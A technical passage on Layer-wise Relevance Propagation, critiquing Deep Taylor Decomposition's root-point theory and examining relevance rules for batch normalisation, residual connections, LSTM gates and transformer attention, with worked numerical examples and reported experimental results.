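The derivatives are evaluated at x̃. If f(x̃) = 0, x̃ is called a root point. The remaining terms then add up to roughly f(x), and each can serve as the relevance of one input. For a photograph of a cat, a good root point would be a similar photograph without the cat.

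Montavon and colleagues explain why this does not work well for a whole network at once. The nearest root point of a deep network usually looks identical to the original image, so the differences x_i − x̃_i mean nothing to a viewer. The search for it is also slow and may fail. Deep Taylor Decomposition therefore expands one neuron at a time. It treats the relevance R_j of neuron j as a function of the activations in the layer below, chooses a root point ã^(j) for that neuron, and adds up the terms that each lower neuron receives:

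R_i = Σ_j (a_i − ã_i^(j)) · ∂R_j/∂a_i

The same step then applies to the next layer down.

"Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition" calls a relevance map consistent if its scores are nonnegative and sum to the model's output. The paper acknowledges that very different maps meet this requirement, including one that spreads the output evenly over all pixels and one that assigns all of it to the first pixel. The choice of root points has to rule out such maps.

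### From a search direction to a rule

Take a ReLU neuron whose relevance equals its activation:

R_j = max(0, Σ_i a_i w_ij + b_j)

The relevance reaches zero wherever the weighted sum does, so there are many possible root points. To select one, start at the actual input a and move along a direction v until the sum is zero. The root point is ã = a − t·v, and solving for the step length gives t = R_j / Σ_k w_kj v_k. The derivative of R_j with respect to a_i is w_ij, so the expansion becomes

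R_i = Σ_j (w_ij v_i / Σ_k w_kj v_k) · R_j

where each neuron j can have its own v. Setting v_i = w_ij gives the w²-rule, which corresponds to the nearest root point when inputs can take any value.

ReLU activations cannot be negative, but the nearest root point may have negative coordinates. Because the nearest permissible root can be hard to find, Montavon and colleagues searched only along the line on which inputs with positive weights shrink towards zero and the others stay fixed. The search direction v then has v_i = a_i where w_ij is positive and v_i = 0 elsewhere, which gives the z⁺-rule.

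That line is certain to contain a root point only if the bias is zero or negative. If the inputs contribute 0.1 and the bias 9.9, as in an earlier example, the neuron is still active when all its inputs are zero. The short paper *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks* therefore limits the z⁺-rule to ReLU neurons with positive inputs and a negative bias. Trained networks often have positive biases, so people regularly apply the rule to neurons that its derivation does not cover.

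The neuron h1 = ReLU(3x1 − x2) from the first worked network shows how much freedom the choice of v leaves. Its activation at the input (1, 2) is 1.

| Rule | Direction v | Root point | Shares of x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (1, 2) | (0, 0) | (3, −2) |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | (2, 2) | (0.5, 1.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| z⁺-rule | (1, 0) | (0.67, 2) | (1, 0) |
| w²-rule | (3, −1) | (0.7, 2.1) | (0.9, 0.1) |
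| Equal shares | (0.33, −1) | (0.83, 2.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Everything to x2 | (0, −1) | (1, 3) | (0, 1) |

None of these root points has a negative coordinate, and the last four rows are consistent. The last row gives all the relevance to x2, the input that lowers h1, because raising x2 to 3 switches the neuron off. Setting v = (s1/3, −s2) gives any shares s1 and s2 that add up to 1. Preferring nearby root points does not lead to the z⁺-rule either, since the w²-rule's root point is slightly closer to (1, 2).

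PatternAttribution, which Kindermans and colleagues designed to correct LRP, also fits the formula, with v set to the signal direction estimated from data. Because Deep Taylor Decomposition covers both an LRP rule and its proposed correction, it gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

### What changes in a deep network

The derivation so far requires a neuron's relevance to equal its activation, or its activation times a constant c_j. In a deep network, however, c_j depends on the layers above. Montavon and colleagues propose two solutions. The first trains an additional model to predict relevance from the activations below, which conserves relevance up to the model's prediction error. The second needs no training and treats c_j as constant. The constant then cancels from the general rule, so the one-layer rules carry over unchanged.

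To defend this shortcut, they assumed that the layer above uses the z⁺-rule. Without pooling, this gives

c_j = Σ_l w_jl⁺ R_l / Σ_k a_k w_kl⁺

Deep Taylor Decomposition treats c_j as roughly constant because a_j is only one of many terms in the denominator, so changes in it should have little effect. But the relevance R_l in the numerator can change as well. Suppose the output is y = ReLU(a1 − a2), with a1 = 3 and a2 = 2. The z⁺-rule gives the whole output of 1 to a1, so c_1 = 1/3. If c_1 were constant, the relevance of a1 would have a derivative of 1/3 with respect to a1 and reach zero at the root point a1 = 0. The actual derivative is 1, and the actual root point is a1 = 2.

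Montavon and colleagues tested the training-free and trained versions on images of two handwritten digits side by side, using a network that detected whether a digit from 0 to 3 was present. Both versions put less relevance on the distracting digit than a single Taylor expansion of the whole network did. The training-free version's maps looked about as good as the trained version's, and Montavon and colleagues took this as evidence that the approximation works in practice. But the network had only one output, so the experiment could not test whether the maps depend on the class. They had also kept all biases at or below zero during training.

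### The objections of Sixt and Landgraf

A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions, and its gradient is constant within each. Sixt and Landgraf point out that a first-order expansion is exact only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. Otherwise the gradient at the root point may differ greatly from the gradient at the input, and nothing limits the error. The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, so many are tiny.

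Non-positive biases do not solve this, although Montavon and colleagues introduced them to guarantee a root point at the origin. For example, the neuron ReLU(x − 1) has an activation of 2 at x = 3. At x = 0 both its activation and its slope are zero, so an expansion there would give x no relevance. To recover the activation of 2, the expansion has to start from x = 1, the edge of the region where the neuron is active.

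Sixt and Landgraf argue in their first proposition that working layer by layer does not enlarge the permissible regions. The proof treats the relevances of a layer as one function. A single neuron's relevance, however, can stay linear over a larger region, because another neuron may switch off without affecting it. The requirement to stay within some linear region remains, and the training-free version does not enforce it.

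**Constant root points.** If small changes to a layer's input leave its root point where it is, the second proposition gives

R(x) = R(x̃) + ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃)

With a root point at zero and R(0) = 0, Deep Taylor Decomposition reduces to gradient × input. A fixed root point per region is a natural choice because it has to be found only once, but the result has the gradient noise that the method was supposed to avoid.

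The formula holds as written only if all neurons in a layer share a root point, whereas Montavon and colleagues gave each neuron its own. With separate constant root points, the recursion gives

R_i = Σ_j (∂f/∂a_j) · w_ij · (x_i − x̃_i^(j))

In the worked network, fixing the root points at (0.67, 2) for h1 and (0, 0) for h2 yields the z⁺ map, (3, 2), whereas gradient × input yields (7, −2). So constant root points do not always reduce the method to gradient × input. But when root points are constant, every layer above the first hidden layer affects the map only through the gradient, whatever root points one chooses there.

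The third proposition concerns root points that change with the layer's input. Under the z⁺-rule, for example, the root point for h1 is (x2/3, x2). The recursion differentiates each relevance again at the next layer down, so the relevance map depends on both where the root point is and how fast it changes with the input.

A single activation is enough to show the consequence. Suppose f(a) = a, so that the relevance is a − ã(a), and let a = 4. Choose the root point

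ã(a) = 1 + k(a − 4)

At a = 4, the root point is 1 and the relevance is 3, whatever k is. The derivative passed to the layer below is 1 − k. Setting k to 0 leaves the signal unchanged, setting it to 1 removes the signal, and setting it to 3 doubles the signal and reverses its sign. With a separate k for each neuron, an analyst could steer relevance towards almost any inputs. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory can justify any explanation. This is a serious problem for the theory, but it does not show that a particular rule produces bad maps.

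**Smooth activation functions.** Replacing ReLU with softplus, a smooth function of similar shape, would remove the boundaries between regions. But softplus has a nonzero second derivative, whereas ReLU's is zero away from its kink. Each layer of the recursion differentiates the expression from the layer above, so a network with n layers produces derivatives up to order n. Sixt and Landgraf say it is unclear how these long chains of derivatives behave. An accurate expansion around a distant root point might also need an impractical number of higher-order terms.

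### Do the root points lie in the right region?

To test the training-free version, Sixt and Landgraf built a network with three ReLU layers, ten inputs and ten hidden neurons per layer. They left it untrained, with random weights and non-positive biases, because a single counterexample would refute a general claim. They then drew 1,000 random inputs for which the network's output was above 0.1 and computed the root points explicitly.

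Deep Taylor Decomposition requires every root point to lie in the same region as the input, meaning that a path connects the two points along which the gradient never changes. The experiment tested only whether the gradients at the two points were equal, which is a weaker condition. Even so, only 38.7% of the root points passed for LRP-γ with γ = 1, and LRP-0, the w²-rule and the z⁺-rule also fell short of 100%. For LRP-γ, 13.85% of the root points gave exactly the same network output as the input, so comparing the two points cannot explain that output.

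The exact percentage needs some caution. Unequal network gradients do not always make a root point invalid, because one neuron's relevance can stay linear after another neuron switches off. Also, the paper's text computes the step from the input to the root point using the neuron's activation, as the theory requires, but the pseudocode uses the neuron's relevance. In the worked network, h1 has an activation of 1 and a relevance of 2, so the pseudocode doubles the z⁺-rule's step. It ends at (0.33, 2), where the weighted sum is −1 and the neuron is off, instead of at (0.67, 2). If the experiment followed the pseudocode, some of the failures may come from the longer step. The objection does not depend on the experiment, though, because the constant-factor model also places a root point in the wrong region in the example with y = ReLU(a1 − a2).

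### Rules without a derivation

Without the derivation, the rules are heuristics to be judged by their results, as they were before 2017. They can reasonably be defended on those grounds, because the composites' measured advantage in locating objects does not depend on where their rules came from. Sixt and Landgraf note that the 2019 overview that introduced LRP-γ already left the choice of rules largely to users, advising them to inspect the network's layers and ask people which explanation they understand best.

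Choosing rules by experiment has also worked better here than following the theory. The training-free version of Deep Taylor Decomposition calls for the z⁺-rule in every layer except the first, which produces maps that hardly depend on the class. Experiments revealed this failure and led to the composites. But choosing by experiment is only reliable if the tests detect such failures. The z⁺-rule came first on the CLEVR-XAI benchmark, although its maps barely changed with the answer. Rules that work on photographs also may not work on a different architecture or kind of data.

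Some researchers have kept the framework and tried to choose better root points. *Effective Optimization of Root Selection Towards Improved Explanation of Deep Classifiers* (2024) accepts that root points can lie outside the locally linear region and treats choosing them as an optimisation problem. Two papers from 2026 instead start from different mathematics.

### Relevance as a measure on paths

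Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, begin with walks, which are paths through the network with one neuron in each layer. They require the relevances of all walks to sum to 1 and the relevance of a set of walks to be the sum of its members. These are the rules of probability, except that relevance can be negative. They also assume that each step depends only on the neuron directly above, so the relevance of a walk is a product:

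R(n_0, …, n_L) = R(n_L) · R(n_(L−1) | n_L) · … · R(n_0 | n_1)

Here n_0 is the input, n_L is the output neuron, and each conditional term is the share that one neuron passes to the next. An input's LRP score is the sum over all walks that begin at that input. Xiong and colleagues prove that LRP's backward pass computes these sums efficiently, in the same way as message passing, a standard algorithm for computing probabilities.

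The first worked network has four walks.

| Walk | LRP-0 | z⁺-rule |
|---|---|---|
| x1, h1, y | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| x2, h1, y | −0.8 | 0 |
| x1, h2, y | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| x2, h2, y | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying the inputs' totals by the output, 5, gives back the maps (7, −2) and (3, 2). Both columns are valid normalised measures, so the framework does not favour either rule. Xiong and colleagues state that the matrices of shares depend on the choice of LRP rule.

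Their framework does define something that ordinary LRP scores leave out, the joint relevance of neurons in different layers. To test it, they measured how two groups of neurons, A and B, interact:

f(x) − f(without A) − f(without B) + f(without both)

On a small network for handwritten digits, joint relevance had a correlation of 0.95 with this interaction, compared with 0.46 for the sum of the groups' separate LRP scores. For channels in VGG-16 the correlations were 0.53 and 0.0005, and for clusters of neurons 0.40 and 0.33. Sums of separate scores aren't designed to capture interactions, so they are a weak baseline. The results support joint relevance but don't show which propagation rule should supply the shares.

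### Relevance as optimal transport

Gibaru and Nyiri derive LRP from an optimisation problem. Optimal transport is the study of how to move a quantity from one arrangement to another at the lowest cost. Here the quantity is relevance, and each neuron must pass on exactly what it receives. The cost is the relative entropy between the shares p_ij that neuron j passes down and a set of reference shares q_ij. Relative entropy measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are the same. For non-negative shares, the cost of one layer can be written as

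Σ_j R_j Σ_i p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

Gibaru and Nyiri define the reference as the fraction of a neuron's input that came from each neuron in the layer below during the forward pass. Positive contributions give the z⁺-rule. Signed contributions give LRP-0 when relative entropy is extended to negative numbers, and LRP-αβ follows similarly.

The cost reaches its minimum of zero only when p_ij = q_ij, so the optimisation returns whatever shares the analyst chose as the reference. At h1, a reference of (1, 0) gives the z⁺-rule's shares, and (0.9, 0.1) gives the w²-rule's. Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that "the rules become the choice of a reference".

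The principle is more useful when the reference and the conservation requirement conflict. Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation, the slow method from the previous section, came from comparing whole flows edge by edge instead of the shares at each neuron. The framework also covers networks with discontinuous outputs, such as mixture-of-experts models that send each input to one of several subnetworks.

It can also trace which hidden units carry the relevance of a chosen part of an image. In 200 photographs of cats and dogs, the head received about 2.5 times as much relevance per pixel as the body, and the relevance of the two parts passed through largely different channels of VGG-16. This analysis requires a non-negative reference, so it cannot use LRP-0.

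Requiring the reference to contain the signed contributions exactly as the network computes them would select LRP-0 and bring back the noise of the gradient. To prefer a smoother rule, an analyst needs a reason from outside the optimisation problem, such as a faithfulness test or the purpose of the map.

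## Why does the way a network is written down change its relevance?

LRP computes its shares from a network's intermediate values, and two networks can have different intermediate values but the same output for every input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

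Network f subtracts 1 after the first ReLU, and g subtracts it before. They compute the same function, because the order changes the input to the final ReLU only when x1 is below 1, and then both outputs are 0. For the input (3, 1), both networks output 1, but LRP assigns the inputs relevances of (1.5, −0.5) in f and (2, −1) in g.

In f, the output neuron receives 3 from x1, −1 from x2 and −1 from its bias. These maps leave biases out of the denominator, so LRP divides 3 and −1 by their sum, 2. In g, a hidden neuron has already subtracted 1 from the 3, so the output neuron receives 2 and −1, and LRP divides them by their sum, 1.

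If the denominators include the biases, LRP-0 equals gradient × input and gives (3, −1) for both networks. The z⁺-rule also gives both networks the same map, (1, 0), but for other pairs of equivalent networks its maps can differ. Take y = 2x1 + x2 with both inputs at 1. If a single layer computes y, the z⁺-rule gives (2, 1). Another network can compute the same y in two layers, first u = x1 + x2 and v = x2, then y = 2u − v. There the z⁺-rule drops the negative contribution of v, passes all the relevance to u, and splits it evenly between x1 and x2, which gives (1.5, 1.5).

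Derivatives avoid this problem because the chain rule gives the same result whichever steps the network uses to compute a function. Integrated Gradients averages derivatives, so it is invariant too. With (0, 0) as the reference input, it gives (1.5, −0.5) for both f and g.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) justifies requiring implementation invariance on the grounds that scores may otherwise carry information about the architecture. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, agree that invariance is desirable but point out that LRP passes messages through the network, so the structure affects the result by design. This dependence on structure can help someone who wants to know how a network reaches its output. It is harder to defend when an engineer merges two linear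 steps into one to save time, because the merge doesn't change what the network has learned.

### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation is a common case of two such steps. During training, it rescales the values in a network to a standard range, using the mean and variance of the current batch of examples. After training, these statistics are fixed, and the layer only multiplies and shifts:

BN(z) = c·z + d, with c = g/s and d = b − cμ

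Here μ and s are the mean and standard deviation recorded during training, and g and b are a learned scale and shift. If the layer follows a linear layer with weights w and bias b_L, the two together are equivalent to one linear layer with weights c·w and bias c·b_L + d.

An analyst can pass relevance through batch normalisation unchanged, treat it as a separate layer with bias d, or merge it into the linear layer before propagating relevance. Suppose the linear layer computes z = 3x1 − x2 and batch normalisation computes cz + d, with c = −1 and d = 2, followed by a ReLU. For the input (1, 2), z and the output are both 1. The merged neuron is ReLU(−3x1 + x2 + 2). In the table, the separate layer uses LRP-0 with d in the denominator, and the column headings give the rule for the linear layer.

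| Treatment of batch normalisation | z⁺-rule | LRP-0 with biases included |
|---|---|---|
| Passed through unchanged | (1, 0) | (3, −2) |
| Separate layer | (−1, 0) | (−3, 2) |
| Merged | (0, 1) | (−3, 2) |

The leave-one-out scores are −3 for x1 and 1 for x2, so x1 lowers the output and x2 raises it. The negative scale reverses the sign of z, so passing relevance through unchanged wrongly marks x1 as evidence for the output. LRP-0 gives the same map whether the layers are separate or merged. The z⁺-rule gives three different maps, and only the one for the merged layer credits x2.

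Merging makes no difference in this arrangement when c is positive and the rule leaves biases out, because c multiplies every weight into the neuron and cancels in the fraction. Some networks instead place batch normalisation after the activation function, so each input of the next linear layer has its own scale and shift. An inactive neuron then contributes d_i·w_ij to the next layer and can receive relevance even though its activation is zero, whereas after merging it contributes nothing.

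Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks*, derived the merged weights for both arrangements and compared merging with passing relevance through. For a CIFAR-10 network with seven convolutional layers and 93.8% accuracy, merging made the objects stand out more clearly, especially against uneven backgrounds. The difference was small for a convolutional network that classified handwritten digits.

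Guillemot and colleagues judged these maps only by eye, and merging did not always help. For fully connected digit classifiers with batch normalisation, the maps highlighted the whole centre of the image with or without merging, although the networks classified more than 97% of the digits correctly. A similar network without batch normalisation gave useful maps. They suggest that the digits' fixed position may be the cause.

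### Measuring the effect of merging

Canonization rewrites a network into a standard form with the same output. Pahde and colleagues measured its effect on four image classifiers, using up to 640 photographs from each of 50 ImageNet classes. They tested one composite with the z⁺-rule in the convolutional layers and another with LRP-αβ (α = 2, β = 1). They measured faithfulness by blurring the most relevant regions and averaging the fall in the class score. They also measured the share of relevance inside a box around the object. Each cell gives the result before and after canonization, and higher is better.

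| Network | Faithfulness, z⁺ | Faithfulness, αβ | Share in box, z⁺ | Share in box, αβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.64 → 0.71 | 0.65 → 0.77 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.69 → 0.75 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.69 → 0.79 | 0.79 → 0.73 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.68 → 0.81 |

Canonization usually moved relevance towards the object, but it clearly improved faithfulness only on DenseNet. With the z⁺ composite, it also made the maps much less sensitive to small changes in the image on DenseNet, where average sensitivity fell from 0.63 to 0.19, but more sensitive on EfficientNet, where it rose from 0.12 to 0.21.

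Canonization made the αβ composite worse on EfficientNet by both measures in the table. Pahde and colleagues conclude that this composite does not suit the architecture, although it was as faithful as the z⁺ composite before canonization. An analyst who changes the form of a network may therefore have to choose the rules again. On VGG-13, canonization also changed which value of γ in the lowest layers gave the most faithful maps.

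Canonization does not make z⁺ maps depend on the class. With the z⁺-rule in every layer, the similarity between maps for the true class and a random class was 1.00 on VGG-16 before and after canonization. On DenseNet, the similarity rose from 0.75 to 0.89. Pahde and colleagues attribute such increases to the maps concentrating more on the object, but rank-1 convergence would also produce similar maps.

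The comparison was repeated on CLEVR-XAI, where the relevant object depends on the question. When the first layer used a rule for bounded inputs, the share of top-ranked pixels on the required objects rose from 0.54 to 0.63 for complex questions and stayed at 0.70 for simple ones. With the z⁺-rule in every layer, the share fell slightly for both kinds of question.

### When merging is not straightforward

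If a convolution follows batch normalisation and pads its input with zeros, the merged layer needs a bias that varies near the image's edges, which standard convolutions do not have. DenseNet is also difficult to merge because a ReLU separates batch normalisation from the next convolution. Pahde and colleagues replace this ReLU with a threshold function before batch normalisation, so that batch normalisation comes directly before the convolution and can merge with it. With t = μ − bs/g, the value at which batch normalisation gives zero, the new function is max(z, t) for a positive scale and min(z, t) for a negative one. (Their printed condition for a negative scale is z < −t, but the original and rewritten networks are equal only with z < t.)

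As a side effect, this new form can give relevance to a neuron that is off in the original network. Suppose batch normalisation subtracts 2 and the next weight is 1. At z = 1, the original ReLU outputs 0 and contributes nothing. The threshold function outputs 2, and a new bias of −2 cancels it. The output is still 0, but the neuron now contributes 2 and can therefore receive relevance. DenseNet's maps improved despite this, so the new form is useful there, but producing the same outputs does not make it the only correct form.

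### Dividing relevance at a skip connection

A residual block adds the output of several layers, h_m, to the signal that a skip connection carries around them, h_s. LRP-0 can treat this addition as a neuron with two inputs. If h_s = 3 and h_m = −2, then h_s receives 3 times the relevance of the sum and h_m receives −2 times. These shares become extreme when h_s and h_m nearly cancel.

Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, considered two other rules. Symmetric splitting gives each branch half of the relevance, even if one of them contributes nothing. Ratio-based splitting uses absolute values:

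R_s = |h_s| / (|h_s| + |h_m|) · R

R_m = |h_m| / (|h_s| + |h_m|) · R

With values of 3 and −2, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, so the branch that lowers the sum receives positive relevance, as in Bach and colleagues' example with absolute values.

Ratio-based splitting also depends on how the network is written. For example, if the skip connection carries x1 and the other branch computes x2 − x1, their sum is x2, so x1 has no effect. When x1 = 2 and x2 = 3, the branches carry 2 and 1. Ratio-based splitting sends 2 units of relevance through the skip connection to x1. If the other branch uses the z⁺-rule, it sends its 1 unit to x2, so the relevance of (x1, x2) is (2, 1). Merging the branches first gives (0, 3). Real residual blocks contain ReLUs, so an analyst usually cannot merge the branches and has to choose how to split the relevance.

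### How well does the ResNet rule work?

Otsuki and colleagues tested ratio-based splitting on ResNet-50, with the z⁺-rule in the linear and convolutional layers. Their main score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, averaged over 1,000 images. On ImageNet, their method scored 0.545, compared with 0.371 for Grad-CAM and 0.011 for their LRP-ε baseline. On a dataset of bird photographs, it scored 0.582, compared with 0.457 for the best alternative.

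The splitting rule accounts for only a small part of the advantage. Symmetric splitting scored 0.517 on ImageNet, and both rules scored 0.510 when skip connections without weights of their own received no relevance. Heat Quantization, a final step that rounds the pixel scores to a few levels, made a larger difference, raising the score from 0.376 to 0.510 in the test of this step. The score without rounding is almost the same as Grad-CAM's.

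Rounding can create ties between pixels, but it cannot reverse their order. Insertion and deletion curves depend only on the order of the pixels, so the gain must come from how the software orders tied pixels. If it takes them row by row, for example, whole areas of the picture appear together, which may help the classifier recognise the object. Applying the same rounding to every method would be a fairer comparison.

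The choice of propagation rule mattered more than the splitting rule. The score rose to 0.644 with LRP-ε in the later blocks and the z⁺-rule in the earlier ones. Otsuki and colleagues also passed relevance through batch normalisation unchanged, which can credit the wrong inputs when a scale is negative. They did not test whether merging the batch normalisation first would improve the maps.

They counted a map as a failure if it scored no higher than Grad-CAM's average of 0.371, and 311 of the 1,000 maps failed. They then examined the 100 maps with the lowest scores:

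| Fault | Maps |
|---|---|
| Too little of the relevant area highlighted | 40 |
| Too much of the image highlighted | 25 |
| The wrong area highlighted | 35 |

These are the worst cases, so the proportions may differ among the other 211 failures. Otsuki and colleagues connect the most common fault with their method's tendency to keep relevance off the background, and suggest adjusting the splitting rule. That may not help with the 35 maps that highlighted the wrong area. They also could not explain the grid patterns that ratio-based splitting produced. The skip connections that reduce the image's resolution may contribute, because in a standard ResNet-50 they use only one location in four.

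### Grouping a product

Transformers multiply activations by one another, so LRP needs a rule for dividing relevance between the factors. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, gives each of the two factors half. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the result then depends on the order of multiplication. The paper's example is y = x1x2x3 with values of 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24.

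If the network computes (x1x2)x3, the last multiplication gives a relevance of 12 to x3 and 12 to the product x1x2. The earlier multiplication divides that 12 equally, so x1 and x2 get 6 each. If the network computes x1(x2x3) instead, x1 gets 12, and x2 and x3 get 6 each.

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, (x1x2)x3 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| AttnLRP, x1(x2x3) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
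| Integrated Gradients from zero | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out score | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

The factor that is multiplied in last receives the most relevance, even though setting any of the three factors to zero reduces the output from 24 to 0. Gradient × input assigns 24 to each factor, which matches the leave-one-out scores and does not depend on how the factors are grouped. However, its scores add up to 72, three times the output.

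The same choice arises in attention layers. For each element of the input, such as a word or a pixel, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares queries with keys and uses the results to combine the values. Linear attention omits the softmax, the function that normally turns the comparisons into weights that sum to 1. If the matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, a linear attention layer can compute either (QKᵀ)V or Q(KᵀV) and get the same output.

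The order changes how much relevance passes through each matrix. With (QKᵀ)V, half goes through the values and a quarter each through the queries and keys. With Q(KᵀV), the queries get half. Let q, k and v be the maps that would result if all the relevance went through the queries, keys or values. Apart from the small stabilising constant, the two maps are

(QKᵀ)V: q/4 + k/4 + v/2

Q(KᵀV): q/2 + k/4 + v/4

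You et al. tested this on images of handwritten digits, reduced to 14 × 14 pixels. They built a one-layer linear attention network in both forms, with the same weights and 85% accuracy. For each image, they compared the two forms' relevance maps with each other and with the leave-one-out scores for single pixels. The table shows the average correlations.

| Method | Between the two forms | With leave-one-out, first form | With leave-one-out, second form |
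|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.37 |

Both forms of AttnLRP are nearly unrelated to the leave-one-out scores, so choosing one form as the standard would make the map reproducible but not faithful. Integrated Gradients is invariant to how the network is written, but it correlates negatively with the leave-one-out scores. Invariance alone is a weak requirement, since a map that gives every pixel an equal share of the output also satisfies it.

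The correlations with leave-one-out should be read with some caution. You and colleagues divided each map by its sum before comparing it. A negative sum reverses the sign of every score and therefore of the correlation, so an average near zero could result from strong positive and negative correlations cancelling out. The result also comes from one small network. In standard attention, the softmax comes between the two multiplications and prevents regrouping, so the experiment does not show how much this fault affects ordinary transformers. The tests that You and colleagues ran on the language model BERT concern the softmax step instead.

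You et al. suggest canonizing larger parts of the attention layer, much as others merge batch normalisation with neighbouring layers, but they have not developed a rule for doing so. For the product of three numbers, one could treat both multiplications as a single operation and divide the relevance equally, which gives (8, 8, 8) regardless of how the numbers are grouped. Each score is still only a third of the leave-one-out score, because the scores must add up to 24.

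## What goes wrong in attention layers, and how well do the repairs work?

LRP's original rules divide relevance among the terms of a sum whose weights stay fixed after training. Transformers also multiply activations by one another, turn scores into weights with softmax, and rescale values with layer normalisation, none of which fits that pattern.

A transformer works on tokens, such as words, pieces of words or patches of an image. Let S_ji be the score from comparing token j's query with token i's key. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights A_ji, which multiply the values V_ip to give the output O_jp for token j:

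A_ji = exp(S_ji) / Σ_k exp(S_jk)

O_jp = Σ_i A_ji V_ip

Here p indexes the components of a value. For example, if two tokens have scores of 1.1 and 0 and single-component values of 4 and 8, their attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The tokens therefore contribute 3 and 2, and the output is 5.

### Gates in recurrent networks

Researchers first had to divide relevance between two multiplied activations in long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). These networks read a sequence one element at a time and store information in a memory cell, which they update at each step:

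c_t = i_t ⊙ z_t + f_t ⊙ c_(t−1)

The signals are the new information z_t and the old cell content c_(t−1). The gates i_t and f_t lie between 0 and 1 and control how much of each signal passes.

The table shows four ways to divide the relevance R of a product between a gate of 0.9 and a signal of −0.8.

| Rule | Gate | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Signal takes all | 0 | R |
| Proportional to the values | 9R | −8R |
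| Proportional to the absolute values | 0.53R | 0.47R |
| Half each | 0.5R | 0.5R |

The proportional rule calculates the gate's and the signal's shares of the relevance by dividing each value by their sum, although the network multiplies them. The shares become very large when the two values nearly cancel in that sum. Leave-one-out scores can't determine how to divide the relevance, because setting either factor to zero makes the whole product zero.

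*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) derives the signal-take-all rule from Deep Taylor Decomposition. In a standard LSTM, the gate is a sigmoid and the signal is a hyperbolic tangent, so their product is sigm(z_g) · tanh(z_s). A sigmoid never reaches zero, so the product is zero only where z_s is zero. The nearest root point therefore differs from the input only in the signal, so the signal receives all the relevance. Samek and colleagues point out that the gate still affects the relevance map because it scales the product and so determines how much relevance reaches it.

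Since Deep Taylor Decomposition can justify almost any rule, experiments are better evidence for a rule than a Deep Taylor derivation. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) found that signal-take-all consistently outperformed the other rules on standard LSTMs.

The argument for signal-take-all, which gives all the relevance in a product to one factor, depends on that factor carrying the information and the other only regulating it. *RUDDER* (2018), which uses LSTMs to trace delayed rewards back to earlier actions, warns that a network may use its gates even though LRP gives them no relevance. *GAMER-MRIL identifies Disability-Related Brain Changes in Multiple Sclerosis* (2023) rejects the rule for its attention mechanism and splits the relevance between the two factors, because both help determine the attention weight.

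Many newer networks compute two branches from the same input and multiply them. In the simplest case, y = x · x, gradient × input gives 2x², twice the output, because x receives full relevance through each branch. Giving each branch half the relevance makes the total equal the output again. *MambaLRP* (2024) uses this half rule for the gates of Mamba, a language model architecture without attention.

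### Why softmax and layer normalisation need their own rules

In attention, gradient × input doubles the relevance of the product A_ji V_ip in the same way. Softmax adds another difficulty because, when all N scores are zero, it still makes every weight 1/N, which cannot be attributed to any of the scores.

A rule can force the scores to share all the relevance anyway, by computing each score's linear contribution to a weight and dividing by the sum of these contributions. For weight A_i, the sum is

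A_i (S_i − Σ_k A_k S_k)

Strictly conserving relevance through softmax can require dividing by the attention weight times the gap between the token's score and the average score. The gap is zero when all scores are equal, so the shares of relevance have no upper limit. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, note that most rules that strictly conserve relevance through softmax can become unstable. They left two earlier versions of LRP for transformers out of their comparison for this reason.

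Layer normalisation has the opposite problem and makes relevance vanish. It subtracts the mean of a token's values and divides by their standard deviation:

y_i = (x_i − mean) / √(variance + δ)

Because the constant δ is tiny, doubling all the inputs barely changes the outputs, so the inputs' linear contributions cancel almost completely. The fraction of relevance lost is variance / (variance + δ). With a variance of 1 and δ = 0.000001, about one millionth of the relevance is left.

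### CP-LRP holds the attention weights constant

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, found that existing explanation methods can severely violate conservation in transformers. Their remedy, conservative propagation or CP-LRP, treats parts of the forward pass as constants. In layer normalisation, it fixes the denominator at its current value, so the operation becomes linear. In attention, it fixes the weights A_ji, which leaves a weighted sum of values, and the ordinary rule applies:

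R(V_ip) = Σ_j (A_ji V_ip / O_jp) · R(O_jp)

Fixing the attention weight amounts to applying the signal-take-all rule, with the attention weight as the gate and the value as the signal, so queries and keys receive no relevance. In software, this takes little more than marking the fixed quantities as constants and computing gradient × input.

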